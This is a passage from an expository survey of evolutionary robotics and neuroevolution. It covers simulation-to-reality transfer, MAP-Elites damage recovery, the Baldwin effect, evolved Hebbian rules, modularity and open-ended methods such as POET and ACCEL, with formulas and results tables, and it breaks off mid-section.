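A network evolved in a crude simulation did better than networks evolved in the real arena, apparently because the simulation varied more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Jakobi had to switch to another type of network after repeated runs in the simulation produced no reliable controller with the earlier type. With this method, enough variation may prevent evolution from finding any controller that works. The designer also has to spot every feature that controllers might wrongly rely on, which Jakobi considered the hardest part.

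### Predicting which controllers will transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) argued in *The Transferability Approach* that high fitness in simulation and good transfer often conflict, because the highest-scoring controllers tend to exploit badly modelled physics. Their algorithm therefore learns where the simulator is wrong and selects for both fitness and transfer.

In the transferability approach, the evolutionary algorithm occasionally runs a controller on the physical robot and measures how far its behaviour departs from the simulation. It uses these few tests to predict the mismatch for all the untested controllers, assuming that controllers which behave alike in simulation will transfer about equally well. It then keeps controllers that no other candidate beats on both fitness and predicted transfer. A fast gait with a large predicted mismatch can survive for a while alongside a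 slower one with a small mismatch, and the experimenter can choose the slower gait at the end.

Koos and his co-authors needed only about ten physical tests per robot to find controllers that worked on a wheeled robot and a four-legged walker. Their method steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator gets wrong, but doesn't repair the simulator. If every good gait depends on badly modelled physics, the search will return a poor one.

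### Over-fitting to a few situations

Even in a perfect simulator, controllers can overfit to the situations that determine their fitness. Pinville, Koos and colleagues listed 12 earlier studies in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2011), none of which had used more than ten situations for evaluation. They proposed using three sets of situations, as is standard in machine learning: a training set to determine fitness, a validation set to estimate generalisation during the search, and a test set used only at the end. The pole-balancing benchmark had no test set held back in this way.

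Scoring every controller on a large validation set would cost too much, so their method, ProGAb, estimates most of the scores. In each generation it scores all 200 controllers in one training situation, and just one of them in all 180 validation situations. That makes 380 evaluations, where scoring everyone on everything would take 36,000. For any other controller c, the estimated validation score is a weighted average of the known scores:

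Ĝ(c) = Σ G(cᵢ)·d(cᵢ, c)⁻² / Σ d(cᵢ, c)⁻²

Here G(cᵢ) is the score of a validated controller, and d measures how differently that controller and c behave in training. Suppose one validated controller passed 170 situations and is at distance 1 from c, while another passed 20 and is at distance 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the estimate for c is (170 + 5) / 1.25 = 140. Selection favours controllers with high training fitness, a high estimate, and behaviour unlike that of the controllers already validated.

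The first task was a simulated T-maze in which the robot received two letters and had to turn left for A followed by X and right for any other pair. The situations differed in the size of the maze and the robot's starting position and angle. Each method was limited to 3.8 million evaluations.

| Situations used for fitness | Validation situations passed, out of 180 (median) | Runs passing at least 150, out of 20 |
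|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 3 | 0 |
| Ten, fixed | 80 | 6 |
| Ten, redrawn every generation | 153 | 12 |
| One, plus ProGAb's estimate | 170 | 14 |

Controllers evolved in a single situation reached the maximum fitness there but failed in almost all others. Scoring every controller in all 180 situations hardly helped. Only one run in 20 succeeded, because the budget then allowed only 110 generations.

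On the test set, ProGAb's controllers passed a median of 150 situations. This test was mild, since its mazes and angles came from the same ranges as before. A second task, collecting four balls in an arena, had a tougher test with a larger arena and more starting positions and angles. ProGAb's controllers averaged 2.63 balls in validation and 2.23 in the test, while controllers evolved on situations redrawn every generation fell from 2.13 to 0.74. The redrawn training situations came from the same set as the validation situations, so validation greatly understated that method's gap to ProGAb. Pinville and colleagues ran all of this in a simple simulator without friction or wheel slip, so the results are evidence about new situations and not about the reality gap.

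Moshaiov and Zadok (2020), in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*, evolved controllers in a simulated maze with 13 targets, then placed them in a very different maze with a single target in the far corner. They compared ordinary feed-forward networks, which turn sensor readings directly into wheel speeds, with networks that first sort the readings into nine clusters and then choose an action for each cluster. Many of the clustering networks reached the target without further training, but none of the feed-forward networks did.

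Moshaiov and Zadok attribute the success to the clusters. A corridor with a wall on the left produces similar readings in any maze, so a response evolved for it should still be useful in a new one. This is plausible, but the feed-forward networks were also worse at reaching targets in the original maze (a median score of 1.8 against 2.1) and were improving more slowly, so some of their failure may be due to too little training. The study used only one test maze, with one starting point and no sensor noise.

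### MAP-Elites and recovery from damage

All these methods look for a controller that will work unchanged in new conditions. An alternative is to evolve thousands of different controllers and choose among them when conditions change. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an algorithm for this, MAP-Elites. It is a quality diversity method, which means it searches for a collection of good solutions that behave differently from one another.

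The experimenter first picks some measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. MAP-Elites fills the grid as follows:

1. Generate random controllers and simulate each one, recording its performance and which cell of the grid its behaviour falls in.
2. Store a controller if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the one already there.
3. Pick a stored controller at random, mutate a copy and simulate it.
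4. Store the copy by the same rule, in whichever cell it falls, and return to step 3.

A slow controller can survive as long as it is the best in its cell. Keeping such controllers also helps the search, because mutating a good controller from one cell often produces a good one for another.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They classified each gait by the fraction of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated evaluations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid held roughly 13,000 gaits. In one of them, the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows, which filled the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The researchers had expected that cell to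 stay empty.

The simulated robot was always intact. When the real one is damaged, many of the stored gaits stop working, and the robot has to find one that still does. It starts with the gait that was fastest in simulation, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits too, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After a single trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for a gait x is

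μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ)·(measured speed of χ − P(χ))

where P is the speed in simulation, χ is the gait the robot tried, and k runs from 1 for identical behaviour towards 0 for very different behaviour. Say that χ should have reached 0.30 metres per second but managed only 0.05. A similar gait, with k = 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.28, drops to 0.08. A very different gait, with k = 0.05 and a simulated speed of 0.25, stays at about 0.24 and becomes a better choice for the next trial. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the best speed it predicts for any gait.

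Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trial (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials, and 90% of recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. The damaged robot regained between half and three quarters of its undamaged speed without diagnosing what was wrong. The undamaged robot used the same procedure to overcome the reality gap, and needed a median of three trials, or 24 seconds, to find a gait that worked outside the simulator. A robotic arm with eight joints also recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

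The hand-designed gait is an easy baseline to beat because it can't adapt. A more informative comparison is with the same kind of trial-and-error search applied directly to the gait settings, without the evolved repertoire. That search found no working gait, so it needed the repertoire to succeed.

This experiment is limited evidence about evolved neural networks, because its controllers were rhythmic leg movements defined by 36 numbers, not neural networks, and no single gait had to generalise. The robot coped because at least one of its 13,000 stored gaits happened to suit the damage, and it could find that gait by measuring its own speed. The method would fail if no stored gait suited the damage.

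By 2025, engineers usually trained walking controllers for legged robots with gradient-based reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They still trained the controllers in simulation, and commonly varied friction, masses and delays between episodes, much as Jakobi had varied corridor widths and wheel speeds in 1997. Researchers still used evolutionary methods to build repertoires of behaviour like the six-legged robot's.

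## Evolving agents that adapt during their own lifetime, 1987 to 2026

The damaged six-legged robot recovered by choosing among gaits that had already been evolved and stored. A genome can also encode a learning rule or a network with memory, which lets the agent change its behaviour after it meets a new condition. Offspring inherit the rule or network, but not what their parent learnt. Selection acts on how well the agent does over its whole life, including the time it spends adjusting.

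### How learning helps evolution search

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed that learning can speed up evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learnt. Their simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations (about a million) brings any benefit. A network with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour one network over another until some organism gets all 20 right by chance.

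Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection present, a 0 makes it absent, and a ? leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The learning is crude. The organism tries random settings of its switches and keeps them if they ever produce the good network. If it has k switches and all its other genes are right, its chance of success on each trial is

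p = 1/2ᵏ

With ten switches left to learning (each marked ?), a random trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the good network, so an organism given 1,000 trials has about a 62% chance of finding it in its lifetime. With five such switches it needs 32 trials on average, and with two it needs four. Replacing a ? with the correct 1 or 0 halves the expected search, so selection can favour organisms that are partly right. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a subset of the genes that would otherwise be useless.

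The same search without learning never solved the problem. An organism that got the right genes by chance would not have helped much, because mixing them with a mate's usually breaks up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan report that a good genotype averaged fewer than one good descendant in the next generation without learning, and more than one with it.

Researchers call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Learning makes a good solution easier to find, and traits that organisms used to learn then gradually become genetically fixed. In the simulation this process remained incomplete, because an organism with only a few switches left to learn sets them correctly within a few trials and gains little from having those last genes fixed.

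Too much learning can slow evolution down, because organisms with good and bad genes end up performing equally well. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

When fixed genes replace learning, generalisation suffers, because selection in stable conditions tends to remove the flexibility that an agent would need if conditions changed. Hinton and Nowlan keep the good network the same throughout, and treat the usefulness of learning in an unpredictable world as a separate argument. If their population ended up with 17 fixed genes and three switches, and a different network then became the good one, an organism could reach only eight of the roughly one million combinations, and the new good network would probably not be among them.

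### Inherited preferences and learned behaviour

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had to recognise the good network once they had it, and the experimenters gave them this ability. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let this ability evolve. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunted them. Agents that ate enough could reproduce, and those that starved or suffered too much damage died. The experimenters did not calculate a fitness score.

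Each agent had two small networks. The action network chose its moves, and the evaluation network turned what it observed into a single number for how good its situation was. The genome fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network. The agent then learnt from changes in its own evaluation:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

Learning made the last move more likely in similar situations if r was positive, and less likely if r was negative. If an agent steps towards a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, r is positive and the agent will learn to approach plants, even though no outside signal has identified them as food. An agent born with an evaluation network that rates carnivores highly would learn to approach them in the same way.

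In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population for more than three million steps, far beyond the original limit, and its inherited preferences and behaviour diverged. In the Baldwin effect, agents that inherit a liking for plants must at first learn to approach them, but over many generations selection builds this behaviour into the starting weights of the action network.

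Once newborn agents behave well without learning, a bad evaluation network costs them little. Ackley and Littman called this "shielding". For example, if agents flee carnivores from birth, a mutation that makes their evaluation network rate carnivores as good may do no harm for a long time, so selection does not remove it. Such an agent could start life doing the right thing and then learn to stop. Ackley and Littman attributed the population's long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction to shielding. (Some writers argue from inherited drives to the goals of AI systems, but the mismatch here arose because the preferences had stopped affecting survival.)

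The original study did not report its learning rates or any statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the study's world as open-source software and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used a short list of soft if-then rules in place of each neural network.

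| Type of agent | Mean survival with neural networks (steps) | Mean survival with rule lists (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but neural agents that did both lasted only 6% longer than those that only learnt. With evolution alone, neural agents did slightly worse than the random agents, while rule-based agents outlasted the random agents by about 150 steps. The choice between neural networks and rules mattered more than evolution did, since rule-based agents that only learnt outlived neural agents that learnt and evolved.

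These runs were less than a thousandth as long as Ackley and Littman's long run, so they do not test the Baldwin effect or shielding, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave for future work. The world also did not change partway through a run, so the runs do not show whether learning helps agents cope with a new one.

Researchers still use the same division between evolved preferences and learned behaviour. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) studied how predators shape the evolution of fear. They evolved the reward functions of simulated prey and predators, which learnt their behaviour by reinforcement learning. Pedersen (2023), in *Bio-Inspired Approaches to Adaptive Artificial Agents*, came closer to testing generalisation. A small evolved network supplied the reward for a reinforcement learning agent, which kept training on that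 reward after conditions changed. The evolved reward made training more stable but improved recovery from the change in only some experiments.

### Evolved Hebbian rules

Some evolved agents adjust without any reward during their lives. They use Hebbian plasticity, in which the weight of a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, applied this rule at every time step:

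Δw = η · (A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

Here oᵢ is the sending neuron's output, oⱼ is the receiving neuron's output, and Δw is the change in the weight between them. Evolution sets the coefficients A, B, C and D and the learning rate η separately for every connection. For example, if a connection has A = 1, B = C = 0, D = −0.1 and η = 0.1, outputs of 0.5 and 0.8 increase its weight by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03. If one output has the opposite sign, the weight falls by 0.05 instead.

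The weights start at random in every episode, so a network has to organise itself before it can do anything useful. Floreano and Urzelai had tried this in 2000 with 12 neurons and four types of Hebbian rule. Najarro and Risi used an evolution strategy on far larger networks. Their simulated four-legged walker had 12,288 connections with five coefficients each, or 61,440 in total. For comparison, they evolved ordinary networks, whose weights stay fixed, with the same strategy.

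Both types of walker evolved on two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. The researchers then tested them on a body with a damaged left front leg. The table gives the average distance over 100 trials:

| Body | Used in evolution? | Hebbian rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

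On the new body, the Hebbian walker covered 43% of the distance it had walked on the intact body, while the fixed walker covered 4% of its own intact-body distance. The Hebbian walker received no signal about which body it had or how well it was walking. Its weights settled within 30 to 80 steps of a 1,000-step episode, guided only by the activity its sensors produced. When the researchers set a third of the weights to zero mid-walk, the Hebbian rules restored them within a few steps.

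These distances come from the best solutions in a single evolutionary run. Performance on the unseen damage varied a lot, with some evolved rules generalising and others not, and Najarro and Risi could not explain the difference. The fixed networks had no memory, so the comparison shows that a walker able to adjust beat one that could not, but it does not show that changing the weights works better than remembering recent observations.

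In a second task, a network drove a racing car from camera images on randomly generated tracks. Over 100 test drives, the Hebbian network averaged 872 points and the fixed one 711. PPO, a widely used gradient-based RL algorithm, had scored 865 in earlier work, and the best method at the time had scored 914. Unlike in the walking task, the Hebbian network did better than the fixed one on the kind of task it had evolved for.

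### Fewer rules, better generalisation

If every connection has its own learning rule, evolution has to set five times as many numbers as there are weights, so it can easily overfit. Animal genomes are much too small to specify every connection in a brain. According to the "genomic bottleneck" hypothesis, this limit forces evolution to find more general rules.

In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, Pedersen and Risi (2021) tested the idea on a four-legged walker with the same number of connections. They began with one rule per connection and repeatedly merged similar rules during evolution. This reduced the number of rules from 12,288 to 384, each shared by 32 connections on average, and the number of evolved coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920.

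The walkers evolved only on the standard body and were then tested with 30 unfamiliar leg shapes. Those with merged rules coped better than those with a separate rule for each connection. Starting with separate rules and then merging them seems to matter, since Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) found it difficult to evolve a small set of shared rules directly in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*.

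One baseline weakens the case for plasticity, though. Networks with fixed weights did about as well on the new leg shapes if they had evolved with noisy inputs. This fits Jakobi's finding that variation in a simulation stops controllers from relying on its accidental details. The new shapes were fairly small changes to the legs, so a fixed gait that tolerated such changes may have been enough. The damaged leg in the earlier experiment was a harder test, but Najarro and Risi did not try noisy inputs as a baseline there.

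### Context+Skill

A network can also adjust through memory while its weights stay fixed. The Flappy Bird controller that coped with changes of up to 75% works this way. In *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context*, Tutum, AbdulQuddos and Miikkulainen built it from three parts whose weights evolved together. The skill module reacts to the current observation. The context module, a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, accumulates information about how the game has responded to the agent's actions. A third network combines their outputs and selects the next action.

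They tested the design in three environments, and in each one they varied the physics more widely in the test than during evolution:

| Environment | What varied | During evolution | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | Both flaps, gravity, drag | ±20% | ±75% |
| LunarLander | Main engine, side engines, mass | ±10% | ±50% |
| CARLA, a driving simulator | Steering and engine response | ±15% | ±35% |

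During evolution, only one of these settings changed at a time. In the test they all changed together, in 10,000 combinations for Flappy Bird, 8,000 for LunarLander and 1,225 for CARLA. The cars also had to drive on a new track with sharper bends.

Tutum and colleagues compared the full network with versions that lacked either the context or the skill module. In Flappy Bird and LunarLander, the full network generalised much better than both, in safety and performance. In one Flappy Bird test, the forward flap was 75% stronger than normal, while the upward flap, gravity and drag were all about 42% weaker. The full network passed all 21 pipes, while the version without a context module hit five and the one without a skill module hit six. Both of these versions tended to rise too fast to come down in time for the next gap, whereas the full network never used the upward flap on its own.

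The full network had 1,207 weights and the skill-only version had 287, so the researchers also evolved a skill-only network as large as the full one. The larger skill-only network generalised worse than the smaller one, apparently because it overfitted, so size alone did not explain the difference.

The driving results were less clear. The full network got closer to its destination than the other two, but it was not consistently safer. For example, it weaved less than the context-only version but kept to its lane no better and perhaps slightly worse. The researchers could do only one evolutionary run per design in CARLA, compared with six in Flappy Bird and five in LunarLander. For all three environments, they report how much better one network did than another, so it is hard to tell how many of the new settings any of the networks mastered.

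### The range of an evolved learning rule

An evolved learning rule can still fail to generalise, because selection rewards it only for handling the changes it meets during evolution. Najarro and Risi evolved a walker on only two bodies. It walked less than half as far with an unseen injury, even though the injured body was the mirror image of one of those two.

Evolving agents under only a few conditions can also favour those that do not adapt. Averaged over the two bodies used in evolution, the fixed walker covered about 1,520 units and the Hebbian one about 1,035. If they had competed in one population, selection would have kept the fixed walker, even though it could barely move on the third body. The Hebbian walker survived only because the researchers evolved the two types separately. The Baldwin effect also favours fixed behaviour, because when the same conditions recur, genes tend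 to encode what agents previously had to learn.

The Context+Skill networks coped with changes several times larger than those they evolved with, and with new combinations of them. But evolution had already varied each of those physical settings, one at a time. An agent that has evolved to cope with slightly weaker gravity may manage with much weaker gravity, while a sideways wind or a failed sensor would be a different kind of change. Only the new track in CARLA added something that evolution had not varied, and its results were the least clear. Najarro and Risi suspect that their walkers would recover reliably only if they evolved on many bodies with randomly chosen damage.

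## Varying the environment during evolution, 2005 to 2026

Evolved networks cope best with the kinds of change they were exposed to during evolution, whether or not they can learn. Experimenters can therefore vary the goal, the body or the terrain from one generation to the next. They must choose which variations to use and how often to change them. Some later methods leave part of that choice to evolution by evolving the environments too.

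### Goals that share sub-problems

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon found that evolution produces modular networks if the goal keeps changing but every goal shares the same sub-problems. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used the same method and tested the results on goals new to the population.

They evolved circuits of NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. (A neuron with two negative weights and a threshold can do the same.) A circuit has four inputs, x, y, w and z, and its fitness is the fraction of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gives the right output. One goal was

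G₁ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. After 20 generations the goal changed to

G₂ = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

where EQ gives 1 if its inputs match. The goal went on switching every 20 generations throughout a run of 100,000. G₁ and G₂ disagree on eight of the 16 combinations, so a perfect circuit for G₁ gets only half the answers right just after the switch. A circuit that always outputs 1 would get three quarters of them right.

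Within a few thousand generations, the populations could adapt to each change of goal almost at once, often in a single generation and usually with one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved for G₁ alone needed about 12 times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to reach a new goal.

The circuits differed in how their gates were connected. Under switching goals, they evolved one group of gates for x and y, another for w and z, and a third to combine the results. Each switch affected only one group. Parter and colleagues found positions in the genome where a single mutation turned an XOR group into an EQ group. Under a fixed goal, the circuits were not modular, although G₁ can be divided in the same way. Non-modular circuits that compute G₁ have the same fitness as modular ones, and there are many more of them.

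The researchers tested how well the circuits adapted to new goals by mixing equal numbers from the two kinds of evolution and recording which group's descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar sub-problems in a new way, descendants of the switching-goal circuits took over in about 75% of runs. They took over in about 70% when one sub-problem was new, for example when an AND replaced an XOR. On randomly chosen functions, which do not divide into the same three parts, each group took over in about half the runs. In a second model, of RNA folding, a history of switching goals helped with new combinations (about 68% of runs) but made no significant difference when one part was new.

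This is a weaker form of generalisation than coping with new conditions at once. A circuit evolved under switching goals still fails a new goal at first, but its descendants solve it sooner. One drawback is that the modular circuits usually had more gates than the best circuits for a constant goal. When Parter and colleagues then held the goal constant and slightly penalised large circuits, the ability to adapt fell within a few tens of generations.

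The goals also have to be related. Switching between randomly chosen functions usually left the population with no good solution that could adapt quickly to both. Alternating goals do not always produce modules. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target was involved. The networks could still produce new forms because they were sensitive to mutation.

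### Over-fitting to past environments

Selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness, so it is puzzling that populations can evolve to be ready for goals they have never encountered. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris and colleagues (2017) explain this by treating evolution as a form of learning. Past environments correspond to the training data and future ones to the test data. The parameters being learned are the strengths of the interactions between genes, which determine how an organism develops and therefore which new forms its mutations can produce.

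A learning system generalises if it picks up regularities that also hold in new data, and it over-fits if it memorises details of the old data. According to Kouvaris and colleagues, evolution can go wrong in the same way. It can find quick fixes, which suit the environments of the past but leave later generations with few useful variations. If so, remedies for over-fitting in machine learning should also help evolution, and they argue that three of them do:

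- Noise in the environment keeps selection from fitting its details, much as variation did in Jakobi's robot simulations.
- A cost on connections removes those that help only occasionally.
- Stopping early helps because the regularities shared by many environments tend to be fitted first and the details of single environments later.

The second remedy can be written as a change to the fitness:

F = average performance − λ · Σ|bᵢⱼ|

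where bᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between genes i and j, and λ is the price of a connection. Suppose λ is 0.1 and two connections both have strength 1. One raises performance by 0.3 in all of ten past environments, so it adds 0.3 to the average and is worth its cost. The other raises performance by 0.3 in only one of the ten. It adds 0.03 to the average and costs 0.1, so selection removes it.

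*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed that selecting for fewer connections can produce modules in neural networks. The networks received eight pixels as input and were evolved to detect whether there were objects on both the left and the right. This task can be solved by judging each side separately and then combining the answers. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), networks selected for performance alone were not modular and adapted slowly to new environments, while selecting for fewer connections as well made them significantly more modular and quicker to adapt.

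Connection costs can produce modularity even when the goal stays the same, so they are a more general explanation than Kashtan and Alon's. Goals that switch every few generations while sharing their sub-problems may be uncommon, but connections in a brain always take resources to build and maintain. Like Kashtan and Alon, though, Clune and colleagues measured how fast networks evolved in new environments, not how well a finished network performed there.

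### What generalists lose

A robot may have to cope with new conditions immediately, using its controller as it is. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019), in *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, point out that adapting is no use if conditions change too quickly, if nobody can monitor them closely enough, or if too much would be lost while adapting. *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2018), an earlier comparison of evolutionary methods on two-pole balancing, found that exposing the evolving controllers to variable conditions was important.

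If conditions stay the same for too long, selection fits the controllers to them, but frequent changes make fitness noisier, so luck has more influence on which controllers are selected. In Pinville's T-maze, controllers generalised better when the training situations changed every generation than when they were fixed. Parter and colleagues found that switching intervals spanning several orders of magnitude worked for their circuits.

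Triebold and Yaman, in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, varied the body in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, two kinds of two-legged walking, and walking on four legs. Each generation evolved on one body from a training set of 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies. The algorithm then tested that generation's best controller on the whole set and kept it if its average score was the highest so far.

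If the average stopped improving, the algorithm set aside the bodies on which the controller did worst and later evolved another controller for them. It therefore often produced several controllers on the harder tasks, each for a different group of bodies. To use them on a new robot, someone would have to know which controller suited it.

The median scores over a wide range of bodies were:

| Task | Evolved on one body | Evolved on 64 bodies |
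|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing (CartPole) | 420 | 765 |
| Two-legged walking (Bipedal Walker) | −9 | 140 |
| Four-legged walking (Ant) | 132 | 1,507 |
| Two-legged walking (Walker2D) | 203 | 729 |

Evolving on more bodies helped in every task, but the generalists did worse than the specialists on the standard body, the only one on which the specialists had evolved. On that body, controllers evolved on 64 bodies had average scores more than 60% lower than the specialists' in both Ant (562 compared with 1,482) and Walker2D (843 compared with 2,420).

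Some of this loss may come from the limited budget. Every run had at most 5,000 generations, so a controller evolved on 64 bodies spent far less time on each of them. Longer runs might narrow the gap, so the results do not show how much performance a generalist has to give up. In Walker2D, even the generalists evolved on 64 bodies handled fewer than 30 of the test bodies well. The study also changed all of a body's legs in the same way, so it did not test damage to a single leg.

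The order of the bodies also mattered. On the two tasks where Triebold and Yaman compared schedules, controllers generalised best when the bodies changed in small, regular steps and worst when they changed by a random walk with large steps. The experimenters had to design the regular sequence by hand, and a good sequence may not be obvious for harder problems.

### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let an algorithm generate the sequence. POET evolves obstacle courses for the two-legged walker together with networks to cross them. A course is defined by the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, the roughness of the ground, and a random seed that fixes the exact layout. Each course has its own network, with two hidden layers of 40 neurons.

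The process begins with flat ground and a random network, and then repeats these steps:

1. Improve each network on its own course with an evolution strategy, using 512 noisy copies at each step.
2. At intervals, choose courses on which the network scores at least 200, and mutate them, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps.
3. Try the parent course's network on each new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50, which means it is too hard for now, or above 300, which means it is too easy. Researchers call this the minimal criterion. Among the remaining courses, give priority to the most unusual ones.
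4. At intervals, try the networks from all the other courses on each course. If one of them beats the course's current network, copy it over.

Up to 20 courses are active at a time, and new ones replace the oldest.

The transfers in step 4 let a network use what it learnt on one course to do better on another. In one run, the network on flat ground had learnt to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and, after several hundred more iterations, learnt to stand up. POET then copied the upright network back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. With further training the upright network scored 349, while the crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

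Wang and colleagues tested whether the networks could have learnt the hard courses directly. They took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new random networks on them with the same evolution strategy. To succeed, a walker had to reach the end and score at least 230. The best of five attempts scored 18 on wide gaps, 40 on rough ground and 14 on high stumps. The walkers usually moved forward a little, then stopped in front of an obstacle. They lost 100 points for falling, so standing still scored better than a failed jump, and small changes to the weights did not lead to better behaviour.

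Training on a gradual sequence of courses often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the harder ones. In this test, a network started on flat ground and moved to a slightly harder course each time it scored 200, with the obstacles growing towards those of the target. It had the same budget that POET had used to reach that target. In the hardest group, the widest gaps were at least twice as wide as on the standard "hardcore" version of the course, and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough. POET solved no courses in this group without transfers.

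These comparisons favour POET, since Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those it had already solved. Direct training might succeed on other courses that POET would never reach. Every test used the same evolution strategy, so the results are still good evidence that the route to a hard task can matter as much as the training method.

POET's results are weaker evidence about generalisation because POET produces specialists. Each network only had to succeed on its own course, which had one fixed layout. A network that jumps the gaps on that course could fail if the same gaps came in a different order.

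### POET with growing networks

The original POET produced less and less variety as it ran. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) revised it in *Enhanced POET*, which generates terrain with compositional pattern-producing networks, the kind that HyperNEAT uses to set weights, so courses are no longer limited to a fixed list of obstacles. The new version also judges how unusual a course is by how existing networks perform on it, and has stricter rules for transfer.

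Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, suspected that a network of fixed size would eventually be too small for the courses. They replaced the evolution strategy with NEAT so that the networks could grow. Their best version also changed the transfer rule. A group of networks could move to another course if its best member was similar enough in structure to the best network there, and the group replaced only one species there instead of the whole population.

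The measure of progress was the number of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared and that some network later solved. This count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations with fixed networks of two 40-neuron layers, but kept rising steadily with growing networks and the new transfer rule.

They then tested each method's networks on the 20 latest courses from each of the three other methods, a test that POET had lacked. The best version left 10% of these 60 courses unsolved, the lowest share of the four methods. Networks from late in a run also coped with more of the other courses from their own run than early networks did. This suggests that a long series of varied courses can produce networks with some general skill, even though the algorithm selects each network on a single course.

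It is less clear that growth was the cause. For most of the run, the best version had fewer neurons than the fixed networks, which makes it hard to believe that the fixed ones had run out of capacity. The best version also used many more evaluations. The choice of transfer rule clearly mattered, since growing networks did poorly when transfers were random or absent. Nasir and colleagues ran each method only twice, because each run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours, so chance may also have played a part.

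### Training one generalist on evolved levels

Another option is to evolve only the environments and train a single network on all of them. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, do this with an algorithm called ACCEL. The network learns by PPO, so its weights come from gradient descent. Evolution supplies the levels, and the fitness of a level is the agent's regret on it:

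regret = score of the best possible policy − score of the current policy

Regret is highest on levels that the agent could solve but doesn't yet. It is zero on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails, and on easy levels, where the agent already does well. Selecting levels for difficulty alone would favour impossible ones. The best possible score is usually unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from how far the agent's rewards exceed its own predictions.

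ACCEL keeps a store of high-regret levels. It trains the agent on a level from the store, makes a few random edits to that level, and adds the edited version if its regret is high enough. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms and adds or removes blocks. Agents trained this way solved 53% of mazes an order of magnitude larger than any in training, compared with 25% for agents trained with PLR, which also selects for regret but draws its levels at random.

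The researchers also trained walkers on POET's kind of terrain, with ten runs of each method:

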